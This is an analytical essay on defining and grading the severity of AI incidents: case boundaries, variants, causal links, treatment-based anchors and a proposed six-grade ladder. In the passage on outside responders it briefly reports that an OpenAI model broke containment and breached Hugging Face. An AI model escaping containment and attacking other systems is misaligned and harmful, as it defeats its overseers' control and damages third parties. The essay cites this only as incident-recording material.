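Suppose a chatbot gives 200 people the same wrong dose of a painkiller. One of them dies and the other 199 feel ill for a day. A rater who counts this as one incident will grade it by the death, while a rater who counts 200 incidents will record one death and 199 minor harms. Both have the same facts and scale, and clearer definitions of "minor" and "severe" would not make their grades agree. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many. Raters need an answer before they start grading, even if it is partly arbitrary.

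### Malfunctions, inherent harm and systems that don't do their job

In 1992, surgeons partly settled what counts as a case by excluding sequelae (harm inherent in the operation) and failures to cure from their severity scale. The distinction is not easy to apply, as the veterinary surgeons found, but it stops raters from grading the operation instead of what went wrong.

The closest AI counterparts are harm from a malfunction, harm inherent in the intended use, and a system that did not do its job. The table shows examples of them and adds misuse, which has no counterpart in surgery. The robot and the search engine are real cases from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), and the other two are invented.

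| Kind of case | Surgical counterpart | Example | Should raters grade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Complication | A warehouse robot punctures a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers go to hospital | Yes |
| Harm inherent in the intended use | Sequela | Google changes its search ranking, and independent Turkish news outlets lose 60–80% of their traffic | Yes, marked as inherent |
| The system did not do its job | Failure to cure | A tool for reading scans misses a tumour | Only if the patient is worse off than without the tool |
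| Misuse | None | A fraudster clones a voice to get a pensioner's savings | Yes, marked as misuse |

The search case shows why an AI scale shouldn't copy the surgeons' exclusion of inherent harm. The Turkish outlets' loss of traffic was arguably inherent, because any change in ranking takes traffic from somebody. But the outlets hadn't agreed to the loss, unlike a patient who accepts an operation's inherent harm in return for its benefits. Excluding inherent harm would also leave harm ungraded when a system was built to cause it and worked as intended. The drawback of including inherent harm is that some ordinary effects of competition will end up on the scale.

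Raters may struggle to tell inherent harm from a malfunction, because they would need to know what Google meant the new ranking to do. Allmendinger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking coders only whether the harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse. Their coders put errors, bias and design flaws under intended use. This coarser split is probably easier to agree on, and it loses little because raters would grade the harm either way.

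The missed tumour is harder to classify. If a radiologist also reads the scan and misses the tumour, the patient is no worse off than before the hospital bought the tool. If the hospital has stopped asking radiologists to read these scans, the patient may well be worse off, and the case belongs on the scale. The rule depends on guessing what would otherwise have happened, and people will dispute some of these guesses.

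Misuse is too common to leave out. Allmendinger and colleagues put 43% of their incidents in a category for malicious actors and misuse, and a scale with only the three surgical categories would have no obvious place for those incidents.

### When a case starts and ends

Paeth and colleagues describe four forms of the boundary problem that the AIID's editors have faced: unclear timing, repeated failures, harm spread across society, and facts that nobody can establish.

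Paeth and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of unclear timing. The incident has no obvious start, because it is unclear exactly when the discriminatory algorithm became part of the decisions about fraud. It has no obvious end either. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the Dutch government about a court ruling, published on 25 November 2026, that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. The scandal had brought down the government almost six years earlier. Paeth and colleagues also see a tension between recording one umbrella event and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident.

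A scale could treat one organisation's continuous use of a system as one case. The case would start with the first dated harm involving the AI and include any later lawsuits, investigations and compensation. Allmendinger and colleagues follow nearly the same rule, and their coders can enter a "no later than" date when the sources show only that the harm had begun by then. For the Dutch scandal, coders would not need to find out when the tax authority installed the algorithm, but they would still need to find an early family that it affected.

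The information is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for 4,276 of 9,001 incidents and dated the others by their database entries. The rule also puts thousands of families with very different losses into one case, so a single grade describes few of them well. (How to combine their harms is a separate problem.)

### The same failure, many times

Car crashes and translation errors are difficult to divide into cases for a different reason, because similar failures recur. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of crashes involving the same Tesla systems often lack technical details, so investigators group the crashes and editors cannot separate them. Translation tools make similar mistakes for many users, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands even if it rarely invents facts.

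McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced the "variant" for such cases. A variant is an incident that has the same causes and involves the same AI system as a known incident, and results in similar harm. They expected generative models to lead to very many reports, and they wanted to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm so that developers could use them in safety tests. Under the current rules of Atherton and McGregor, an event should normally meet all three conditions to count as a variant. If nobody knows which system was involved, editors usually link the two incidents as related instead.

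Because variants must involve similar harm, they should deserve roughly the same severity grade. If a braking fault bruises one driver and kills another, the fatal case is not a variant of the other, although the fault is the same. A rater could grade the first case and apply that grade to its variants, but this saves less work than it seems to, because someone has to judge how bad each harm was before calling it a variant.

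One possible rule is to open a case for every event with its own documented victim, date and outcome, and to add the remaining events as a count to the case they most resemble. If only the death from the painkiller is documented individually, it becomes one case, and the 199 people who felt ill become a second case with a count of 199. This rule is somewhat unfair, because people whom journalists interview will get their own cases, while people with the same injury and no publicity will only be included in a count.

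Atherton and McGregor also let editors record a whole campaign and one event within it as separate incidents, if both records are useful. For example, an influence operation and its most damaging deepfake can each have an entry. This helps people who search the database, but the harm from the deepfake will then count toward two grades. Anyone who adds up grades should count that harm only once.

### Harm spread across society

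It is unclear whether YouTube's election recommendations harmed any individual viewer. Paeth and colleagues say the AIID records such incidents anyway, though they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors should treat such a case as an issue if the source gives only a statistical disparity or an aggregate risk, without identifiable events.

A severity scale could count harm to society as one case if someone has measured an effect on a defined population over a defined period and linked it to a particular system. Raters would then grade the effect on the population instead of guessing at a tiny harm to each person. Under this rule, the YouTube case would probably stay a hazard for now, because the allegation is about what YouTube showed sceptical viewers, not about whether it changed what they believed or did.

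Under this rule, harm that nobody has studied gets no grade, and platforms hold much of the data that a study would need. Companies' disclosures are unlikely to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that the companies involved had listed in their US securities filings. For harms to society such as disinformation, the filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in only 2% of cases. A scale with this rule will therefore understate harm to society, and anyone publishing totals should warn readers of this.

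### Facts that nobody can establish

Some facts will stay unknown however good the reporting system is. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete or destroyed, and that a developer may not know how a customer set up the system.

Even years of official attention may not settle the basic facts. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the Dutch authorities will not for now re-examine the files of children taken into care during the benefits scandal, despite an earlier promise. The number of victims is also uncertain. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026), citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that the Ministry of Finance compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims.

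The AIID hosts a taxonomy of technical failures that handles this fairly well. Its annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and save the supporting passage and their reasoning. Allmendinger and colleagues are stricter and void any label for which the coder hasn't copied a supporting quotation. Harm alleged in a lawsuit counts as reported, but harm that people only fear does not.

A severity scale could give each case a grade for the known harm and, where needed, a second grade for the worst harm that the evidence makes plausible. Raters would record "unknown" separately from "no harm". This would give raters more work, and readers who wanted one answer would sometimes get a range. Organisations that keep poor records would also tend to get lower grades for known harm, which gives them a reason not to improve their records. Publishing the two grades together would weaken that incentive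 but not remove it.

### Counting questions and merging rules

Editors use variants to handle repeats of a known incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question an analyst wants to answer. Its SORT framework builds that question from four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. An example is "Among these subjects with this exposure, how many such events happen per year?"

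In their main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the exposure is a user seeking support about suicide or self-harm. The event is a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The answer depends enormously on what counts as one:

| What counts as one | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A matching AIID entry | 2 | 12 |
| A harm within those entries, as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
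| A matching entry in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| An individual case in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| A conversation, as estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Almost all of the jump in the second row comes from two AIID entries. One is about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Each counts as one entry, just as a single suicide does.

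SORT requires analysts to state their unit before they count, which would have prevented many misleading comparisons. But analysts can ask several valid questions about the same harm, so two teams using SORT could still choose different units. SORT also doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins. A conversation in which a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm may have harmed nobody, so a count of such conversations is partly a count of model failures.

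The merging rules of Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to what a rater needs. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in several steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID number or a news article.
2. A language model removed OECD events that reported no actual harm or in which AI played no part.
3. They grouped records that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other.
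4. A language model decided which records in each group described the same incident.
5. Further checks looked for duplicates that the grouping had missed. A merger at this stage needed a majority of three verdicts.

The researchers told the model to treat reports as one incident if they covered the same occurrence, one continuous episode with the same system and organisation, or a response to either. Separate occurrences of the same kind counted as different incidents, as did the same harm caused by different organisations. This produced 9,001 incidents. The 1,901 in the study's subtitle are only those that the researchers could match to company filings from before and after the event.

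When unsure, the model had to keep records apart, because losing an incident through a wrong merger is worse than leaving a duplicate. That is sensible for a database, but it could distort a table of severity grades. Widely reported events produce the most records, so they have the most chances to leave duplicates. If these events are also more often fatal, the duplicates will make AI incidents look worse than they are. Checking the records with the highest grades by hand would correct most of this distortion, and there should be few enough of them to make that practical.

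The main model and a human coder agreed closely on the labels for 100 incidents (kappa 0.92). But they labeled details such as who suffered the harm, after the records had already been merged into incidents. Their agreement does not show that two people sorting the original records would draw the same boundaries between incidents. Somebody should test this before raters rely on the rules.

### How far the AI caused the harm

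Doubt about cause can easily affect the severity grade. Suppose a man dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and a rater isn't sure that the chatbot made a difference. If the rater compromises on "moderate", the record looks the same as one of a moderate injury that the chatbot certainly caused, and nobody can tell the two cases apart later.

A separate field for the causal link avoids this. It could have four values:

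- **Caused:** the harm would probably not have happened without the system, and no other serious error was needed. The warehouse robot fits here, if the reports are right.
- **Contributed:** the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the system, but other errors or decisions were needed too. The Dutch scandal fits, since the algorithm was only part of the reason for the accusations.
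- **Merely involved:** the system was present, but the harm would probably have happened anyway. A drunk driver hits a self-driving car that is waiting at a red light.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does not settle the question.

Atherton and McGregor use much the same test to decide what belongs in the AIID, so the database should not include cases of mere involvement. That value is still useful during an investigation and for collections with a wider scope. The main definitions do not make these distinctions. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both cover harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to.

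On the form for CSET's second taxonomy in the AI Incident Database, annotators record whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether AI was involved. They answer a separate question about whether the technology can be clearly linked to the outcome.

Separate fields also make disagreements easier to resolve. Two raters may agree that a man died but disagree about the chatbot's role, and a single grade would hide which point they disputed. If later reporting shows that AI played no part in a death, an editor can change the causal field without changing the severity grade.

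People who read only the severity column may blame AI for every death in it, just as they could blame surgery for the cancer deaths in the Vienna records. Published totals should therefore split each grade by causal link and leave out cases in which AI was merely involved.

### Provisional grades and a fixed date for revising them

Raters also need to know what period to grade, because harm can get worse after the first reports. With an observation window, they count only the harm that has come to light by a set date.

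The window should probably open when the harm is first publicly reported, not when it starts. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm started, and for a quarter of the incidents it was at least 485 days after. A one-year window that opened with the harm would have closed before the database date for all of that quarter. The drawback is that harm that stayed hidden for three years has had longer to build up than harm that was reported the same day.

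Raters could give a provisional grade within a month of the first report and a final grade a year after that report. Both periods are somewhat arbitrary, and a pilot might suggest better ones. The suffix "d" in surgical grading is a partial precedent. Dindo and colleagues intended it to show that a patient needs follow-up before anyone can fully judge the outcome, and the grade stands until then.

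A year would have been far too short for the Dutch scandal. A scale could let raters reopen a final grade after a death, a court judgment or an official inquiry, as long as they keep the old grade and date the new one. Some cut-off is still hard to avoid. The Dutch government is proposing to give victims in the Dutch Caribbean until 1 September 2027 to apply for additional support, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Victims of Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal Face 2027 Deadline*. Some families will still be suffering after that date, just as some victims of AI incidents will be after any final grade.

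Raters should revise every case's grade on the same schedule. If they revise whenever new facts appear, they will mostly revise famous cases, because journalists and courts keep returning to them. Grades for famous cases would then tend to rise, while obscure cases kept their first grade. Researchers who compare years should also use grades of the same age. Comparing final grades for 2025 with provisional grades for 2026 would make 2026 look milder, even if nothing had changed.

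## Choose what each grade is tied to

Suppose a housing agency's AI system wrongly rejects a family's claim. The family borrows $3,000 to pay the rent, and a lawyer gets the decision reversed. One rater could grade the case by the help the family needed (a lawyer), another by the measurable harm ($3,000), and a third by whether it fits a phrase such as "moderate impact". A scale has to specify the grade's anchor, meaning which of these determines the grade.

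A good anchor is usually on record, leaves raters little to dispute, and can't easily be influenced by the company or agency whose system caused the harm.

| Anchor | Is it usually on record? | Can raters dispute it? | Can the graded party influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response the event required | Outside help often is, the operator's own repairs rarely | Hardly, if somebody gave the help; more, if nobody did | Yes, if its own response counts |
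| Measured harm | Deaths usually are; losses and numbers of victims often not | Little where there is a figure, a lot where there is no unit | Partly, because it holds much of the data |
| Descriptive words | A rater can apply them to any record | Yes, nearly always | It can't change the words, but it can argue about them |

Descriptive words are the weakest of these anchors, as CSET's "materially affected" showed, though they can cover kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues for grades that only rank AI harms, because exact scores are often arbitrary. That is a good reason to use ordered grades, but not to define them with descriptive words. A rater usually sees one case at a time and has to decide which side of a boundary it falls on, and knowing that one harm is worse than another doesn't determine where the boundary is.

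Coders also seem to agree more easily on the kind of harm than on its severity. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children and tests coder agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but only moderate for "worst-case flags", which presumably require coders to judge severity.

### What "treatment" could mean for AI

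Surgeons chose treatment as their anchor mainly because hospitals write it down. For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent is whatever somebody had to do to put things right:

| Response | Invented example | Who would have a record |
|---|---|---|
| No action | A navigation app sends a driver the long way round | Usually nobody |
| Correction by the user | A shopper cancels an order that an AI assistant placed by mistake | The user, and perhaps the operator's logs |
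| Repair by the operator | A bank unblocks an account that its fraud model froze | The operator |
| Outside professional help | A patient sees a doctor after following a chatbot's advice on doses | The doctor |
| Emergency intervention | Firefighters cut a passenger out of an automated car | Emergency services and the hospital |
| Irreversible loss | The passenger loses a leg | The hospital |

The last row isn't a response at all, but the surgical scale has the same oddity, since death is not a treatment.

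In surgery, treatment always goes to the patient. An AI company may respond to an incident by changing its software, and the size of that change is a poor measure of the harm. Engineers might spend months rebuilding a filter after an embarrassing joke but fix a fatal fault by editing one line. Raters should count only what the harmed people needed. "Repair by the operator" then means a refund, a corrected decision or restored data, not a software patch.

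Operators' responses are also hard to find. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AIID and their 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, on 48 incidents, as responses from the developer or deployer, but only five were official responses. The others mostly recorded the reactions of people such as victims and legislators, or statements that companies made when a journalist or regulator asked. The editors began tagging only in 2023, and they were looking for public statements rather than refunds. Companies may therefore have done much more than the tags show, but a rater who works from the AIID would usually have no way of knowing.

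Treatment works better as an anchor when the harm is medical, and researchers have already used it for AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization (WHO) framework to judge how badly patients could be hurt by mistaken next steps that a language model might repeat. The framework has five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" covers outcomes that need life-saving or other major treatment and that shorten life or cause major lasting harm. However, the clinicians had to predict what treatment an error would lead to, which is harder than looking it up in a patient's notes.

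### When less treatment means a lower grade

The strongest objection to this anchor is that treatment depends on who is available to give it. The International Surgical Outcomes Study (ISOS) group (2019), in *Prospective observational cohort study on grading the severity of postoperative complications*, tested this on 44,814 patients at 474 hospitals in 19 rich and eight poorer countries. The patients had 11,664 complications.

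Investigators at each hospital used written criteria for each disease to judge whether a complication was mild, moderate or severe. Roughly, a mild complication caused only temporary harm, a moderate one usually needed treatment, and a severe one led to a much longer hospital stay, lasting limitation or death. The hospitals also recorded the treatment, and the researchers used that record to work out the Clavien-Dindo grade.

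| Investigators' judgement | Clavien-Dindo I | II | III to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,687 | 2,216 | 1,601 |
| Moderate | 576 | 1,858 | 1,810 |
| Severe | 199 | 245 | 1,472 |

With the grades grouped like this, the intraclass correlation was 0.41 overall, 0.46 in the rich countries and 0.23 in the poorer ones. The ISOS group calls all three correlations poor. The two methods matched on 43% of complications, but 30% would have matched by chance, so unweighted kappa is only 0.18.

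The ISOS group concludes that treatment-based grades tend to make complications look milder in poorer countries. This is most likely because hospitals there use cheaper treatments and often lack operating theatres and intensive care. If so, two equally ill patients can get different grades because only one hospital has a free intensive care bed.

But tying grades to treatment can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. In the table, the treatment-based grade was higher than the investigators' judgement for 48% of complications and lower for only 9%. The ISOS group suggests that hospitals in rich countries may overtreat patients, which would raise grades there.

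Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Thirteen of 153 cardiac arrests were in grade I, which is for complications that need almost no treatment, and 149 superficial wound infections were in grade IV, which is for life-threatening complications. Either some treatments were missing from the records, or the records described everything that happened to the patient and not just the response to that complication. The 207 patients who died had 735 complications, and all of these seem to have counted as grade V, however trivial. Leaving those patients out gave similar results but would not correct errors in the other grades.

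The gap between rich and poorer countries is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.25 to 0.59 for rich countries and 0.05 to 0.38 for poorer ones) and the investigators' judgement isn't a gold standard either. Still, the direction is plausible, and surgeons should be wary of comparing grades between countries with very different resources.

This problem is likely to be worse for AI incidents. A poor hospital doesn't choose to lack intensive care, but a company can choose to do nothing after an incident, and it may have a financial reason to. Suppose two companies' chatbots leak the same medical details about their users. One company pays for counselling and legal advice, while the other ignores every complaint. If the grade depends on the response, the company that helped its users gets the more severe grade.

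There is good evidence from workplace injury reporting that people act on such incentives. US employers must log an injury if it needs more than first aid, so the choice of treatment can determine whether it is logged. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in occupational health. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them to give too little treatment so that an injury would stay off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that the injury needed only first aid.

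In the same survey, 53% of respondents had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47% had felt it from workers. Only 15% thought this pressure had a major effect on the accuracy of the logs. But the respondents were trained professionals with duties to their patients, and staff who handle complaints at an AI company would probably find such pressure harder to resist.

### Ways to stop neglect from lowering the grade

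The simplest solution is to grade harm by the response it required, whether or not anyone provided it. US employers already record time off work this way. According to MTAS's *Physician Recommendation*, guidance from an advisory service for local governments in Tennessee, an employer must log the days off that a doctor recommended even if the worker comes in anyway.

This bases the grade on an opinion instead of a fact. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, if doctors disagree about whether an injury needs treatment and the worker gets none, the employer may decide which opinion is the most authoritative. That gives the choice back to the party being graded. After many AI incidents there is no professional opinion, so a rater would have to imagine what a doctor or lawyer would have advised. A published list of common harms and the help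 they normally require would reduce disagreement, much as the Japanese surgeons' list did for 72 complications.

Raters could also rely on records from outside responders, such as hospitals, courts, banks and the police, because a company can't easily edit those records. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's account of what it had to do in response would be a better basis for a grade than OpenAI's account, although the victim of a breach may have its own reasons to downplay it.

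But outside records exist only for people who got outside help. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no legal file, so the bias from the 27-country study returns even if every company behaves well. Medical records are also confidential, and court cases can take years.

A harm floor deals with neglect more directly. It sets a minimum grade once a certain harm has occurred, whatever anybody did about it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria* (2019) include one for US workplaces. Employers must log any significant injury or illness that a health professional diagnoses, even if it leads to no treatment and no days off. *Appraisal of Intraoperative Adverse Events to Improve Postoperative Care* describes ClassIntra, a related scale for problems during surgery. Its five grades depend on both the intervention required and the patient's symptoms.

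A floor, however, requires somebody to measure the harm or describe it in words, and raters dispute words like "significant." Floors work best for harms that are easy to check, such as a broken bone or a night in custody, and help least with the harms that companies can most easily ignore.

These replies work better together. A rater could grade an incident by the response it required, prefer outside records as evidence of what was required, and raise the grade if the harm reaches a set threshold. This is less objective than looking up which treatment was given, but it removes most of the incentive to do nothing.

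### The trouble with measured harm

Counting deaths and dollars would avoid the problem of treatment, but scales that do so put their boundaries in very different places. An incident that kills one person gets these grades:

| Scale | Grade for one death | Grades above it |
|---|---|---|
| Clavien-Dindo | V | None |
| WHO framework | Death | None |
| OECD monitor, until November 2024 | Death | None |
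| First CSET scale | Severe | Critical |
| MIT expert survey | Substantial | Severe, catastrophic |

The same label can therefore mean different things. In the WHO framework, a patient with a "severe" outcome has survived, while in the MIT survey, "severe" physical harm starts at 100 deaths. "Catastrophic" harm in the survey starts above a million deaths, about 20,000 times the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53.

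These choices can affect a survey's main results. For the MIT survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to divide 100 points between the five grades for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. If "catastrophic" had started at 50 deaths, the percentages would presumably have been much higher. Saeri and colleagues warn that even small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% line.

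Experts in the survey were told to give each risk the highest grade it reached in any type of harm, so the grades have to be comparable between types. They aren't, even for deaths and money, where they imply exchange rates that nobody would choose on purpose. At the top of "substantial", 99 casualties rank with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. At the top of "severe", a million deaths rank with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the start of "catastrophic", the rate is $100,000 per death.

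Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at one level may not be equally severe. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They needed to cover many kinds of harm and used the best rubric they could find, which is reasonable for a survey. A scale for sorting real incidents needs more closely matched anchors, because a company may face consequences that depend on the grade.

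The numbers also make grades look more like measurements than they are. In the survey, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers have the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses severity grades for 1,498 incidents, rejects that assumption and uses only the order of the grades.

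Harms to rights, privacy and mental health are even harder to grade because they have no natural unit. A count of users whose data leaked treats a leaked email address the same as a leaked HIV diagnosis. The number of days someone spent in custody doesn't measure the humiliation of being arrested in front of their children.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied the MIT harm categories to ten incidents. They included the wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither reached "severe" in any single category, although regulators clearly treated both as severe. The main harms were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, which matched no description on the scale. The MIT tracker's newer category for psychological harm also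 has no unit for measuring it. An exact count of Grok's images would only indirectly measure the harm to the people in them.

The company being graded often holds the figures, too. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Outsiders can't easily check that figure. A company that never looked for these signs, or kept poor records, could get a lower severity grade.

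Raters should probably leave the number out when it is very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a harm if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Most of the money grades on the MIT scale span two orders of magnitude, so an estimate that vague would fall across at least two grades.

### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below combines a required response with a harm floor. It is an untested illustration, not an existing standard.

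| Grade | Help that the worst-affected person needed | Harm that is enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or something they could put right themselves | Any actual harm |
| 2 | Repair by the operator, such as a refund, a corrected decision or restored data | Loss of money, data or access that the person can't recover alone |
| 3 | Non-emergency help from outside, such as a doctor, therapist, lawyer or the police | A diagnosed injury or illness; intimate images in circulation, real or fake; a loss of more than a month's income |
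| 4 | Emergency or urgent help, such as rescue, hospital admission or release from custody | Danger to life; more than 24 hours in custody; loss of a home or of more than a year's income |
| 5 | No help can restore what the person lost | Lasting disability |
| 6 | Death | Death |

A rater would use whichever column gives the higher grade. Only help for the harmed person counts, so a software patch or a parliamentary debate doesn't raise the grade. The number of victims and the causal link to the AI go in separate fields. Events that harmed nobody are not on the ladder.

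The cut-offs in the right-hand column are somewhat arbitrary. Measuring losses against income keeps raters from grading a pensioner's lost savings as negligible, but news reports rarely mention a victim's income, so raters will sometimes have to guess it. The ladder also has fewer steps for serious harm to society than the MIT scale, because it grades harm to the worst-affected person and a separate field records how widespread the harm is.

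The table uses five incidents from Richards and colleagues to show how it might work. The two columns of grades give what two careful raters could each defend. The last column applies the definitions MIT FutureTech gave the experts.

| Incident | Rater A | Rater B | What they disagree about | MIT survey scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire truck in Indiana, and a woman dies | 6 | 6 | Nothing that affects severity | Substantial |
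| A security robot collides with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre | 1 | 3 | Whether he needed a doctor | Negligible, if his injuries were minor |
| Fake nude images of female students circulate at a New Jersey high school | 3 | Unknown | Whether the evidence is good enough | No clear grade |
| Scammers with AI-generated pictures pose as Brad Pitt and take $850,000 from a French interior decorator | 4 | 5 | Whether lost money counts as irreversible | Minor |
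| An innocent man in Chicago spends nearly a year in custody after prosecutors use evidence from ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound | 4 | 5 | Whether a lost year counts as irreversible | No clear grade |

The Tesla crash is easy to grade. Raters might disagree about whether Autopilot or the driver was to blame, but they record blame in the causal field. Tesla's response doesn't affect the grade, so the company could not have lowered it by staying silent.

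The robot case shows the drawbacks of grading an incident by the response it required. Many parents would take a toddler to a doctor after such a collision, just to be safe. Rater B counts that visit as outside help, while rater A thinks a child with a few bruises didn't need it. Counting a check-up only if the doctor finds an injury would settle the disagreement, but the grade would then depend on a medical record that the public can't see. The official response was an incident report from the company that ran the robot, the kind of source raters should trust least.

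At the high school, the police never recovered any of the images, though some students and staff reportedly saw them in group chats. Rater A accepts the witnesses' accounts and assigns grade 3, the floor for intimate images. Rater B wants firmer evidence, so records the known harm as unknown and the plausible grade as 3. The raters would need a standard of proof, rather than a better definition of severity, to agree. If one of the students later needed urgent psychiatric care, the right grade would be 4, but newspapers would have good reasons not to report that about a child.

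This case also drew 21 of the AIID's tagged responses, from parents, police, the school and legislators. If the scale counted public reaction, this case would probably rank above the fatal crash.

The scam victim needed a bank, the police and perhaps a lawyer, so the incident is grade 3. She lost $850,000, which is almost certainly more than a year's income for her, so the floor raises the grade to 4. Rater B gives it a 5 because the money is probably gone for good and she reportedly divorced her husband during the 18-month scam. On the MIT scale, the direct loss is minor because it is below $1 million.

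The man in Chicago needed a lawyer and release from custody, so his case is at least grade 4. Rater B argues correctly that nobody can give him back a year of his life, but the same is true of someone who spent two days in a cell. If raters read "irreversible" literally, almost any harm would qualify, and grade 5 would include many cases that don't belong there.

One remedy is to cap lost money and lost time at grade 4. Both raters would then give the scam and the wrongful detention a 4. But two days in a cell would get the same grade as 20 years, which many people would reasonably think is wrong. The scale could add a cut-off for custody, such as five years for grade 5. Raters could check this easily, though nobody could justify the exact number.

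## Grade model failures that have not harmed anyone

Suppose a pharmacist catches an AI system's tenfold overdose before the patient takes it. The ladder has no grade for this event. The patient needed no treatment and has no injury, so a rater has no response to look up and no harm to measure. The rater can only ask what could have happened, and the answer depends on the circumstances the rater imagines. Without the pharmacist, a nurse might have noticed the error, or the patient might have taken every tablet.

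Near misses and test failures need grades so that people can decide which to fix first. They should be graded on a separate scale from actual harm, so that readers can tell a close call from a death. The first CSET scale made this difficult. A shared scale would also penalise testing, because a developer that runs 10,000 tests before release will probably find more alarming failures than one that runs 100, and would look more dangerous if those failures were counted alongside real injuries.

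### Raters agree less about harm that did not happen

Kunac, Reith and colleagues, in *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, had three health professionals review suspected medication problems among children in hospital. The reviewers' kappa was 0.73 for whether a drug event had actually harmed the child, but 0.20 for whether an event was only a potential harm. The lower figure is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval (0.00 to 0.40) is far below 0.73. The reviewers also rated seriousness on a seven-point scale, with kappas between 0.06 and 0.34. Kappa rose to 0.50 when the researchers merged the seven points into "serious" and "not serious".

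Language models also agree less about harm than about accuracy. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini each judged the same 1,500 answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 on whether an answer was accurate, 0.60 on whether it could do harm, and 0.37 on how severe the harm would be. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, human reviewers of chatbot advice on bone stress injuries also agreed least about harm. The researchers suggest this is because harm depends more on the clinical context and each reviewer's judgement than factual errors do.

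*Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* shows how far apart these judgements can be. In this survey, 203 nurses called surgery on the wrong site a "sentinel event", a hospital term for the gravest incidents. But the nurses split over a mislabelled specimen, with 103 choosing "sentinel event" and 110 choosing "moderate harm". They may have been imagining different outcomes, since a mislabelled specimen can lead to a repeat blood test or to an operation on the wrong patient.

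### Medication errors: how far did the error get?

Hospitals have graded medication errors for decades with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body. *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity* lists its nine categories, which run from a mere risk of error to death:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error |
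| B | An error that did not reach the patient |
| C | An error that reached the patient without harm |
| D | As C, but the patient needed extra monitoring |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | An intervention to keep the patient alive |
| I | Death |

Categories B and C differ in whether the error reached the patient, which a rater can often look up. But the index doesn't separate harmless errors by how much harm they could have caused. A tenfold overdose of chemotherapy and a vitamin pill scheduled for the wrong hour are both category B if a nurse stops them before they reach the patient.

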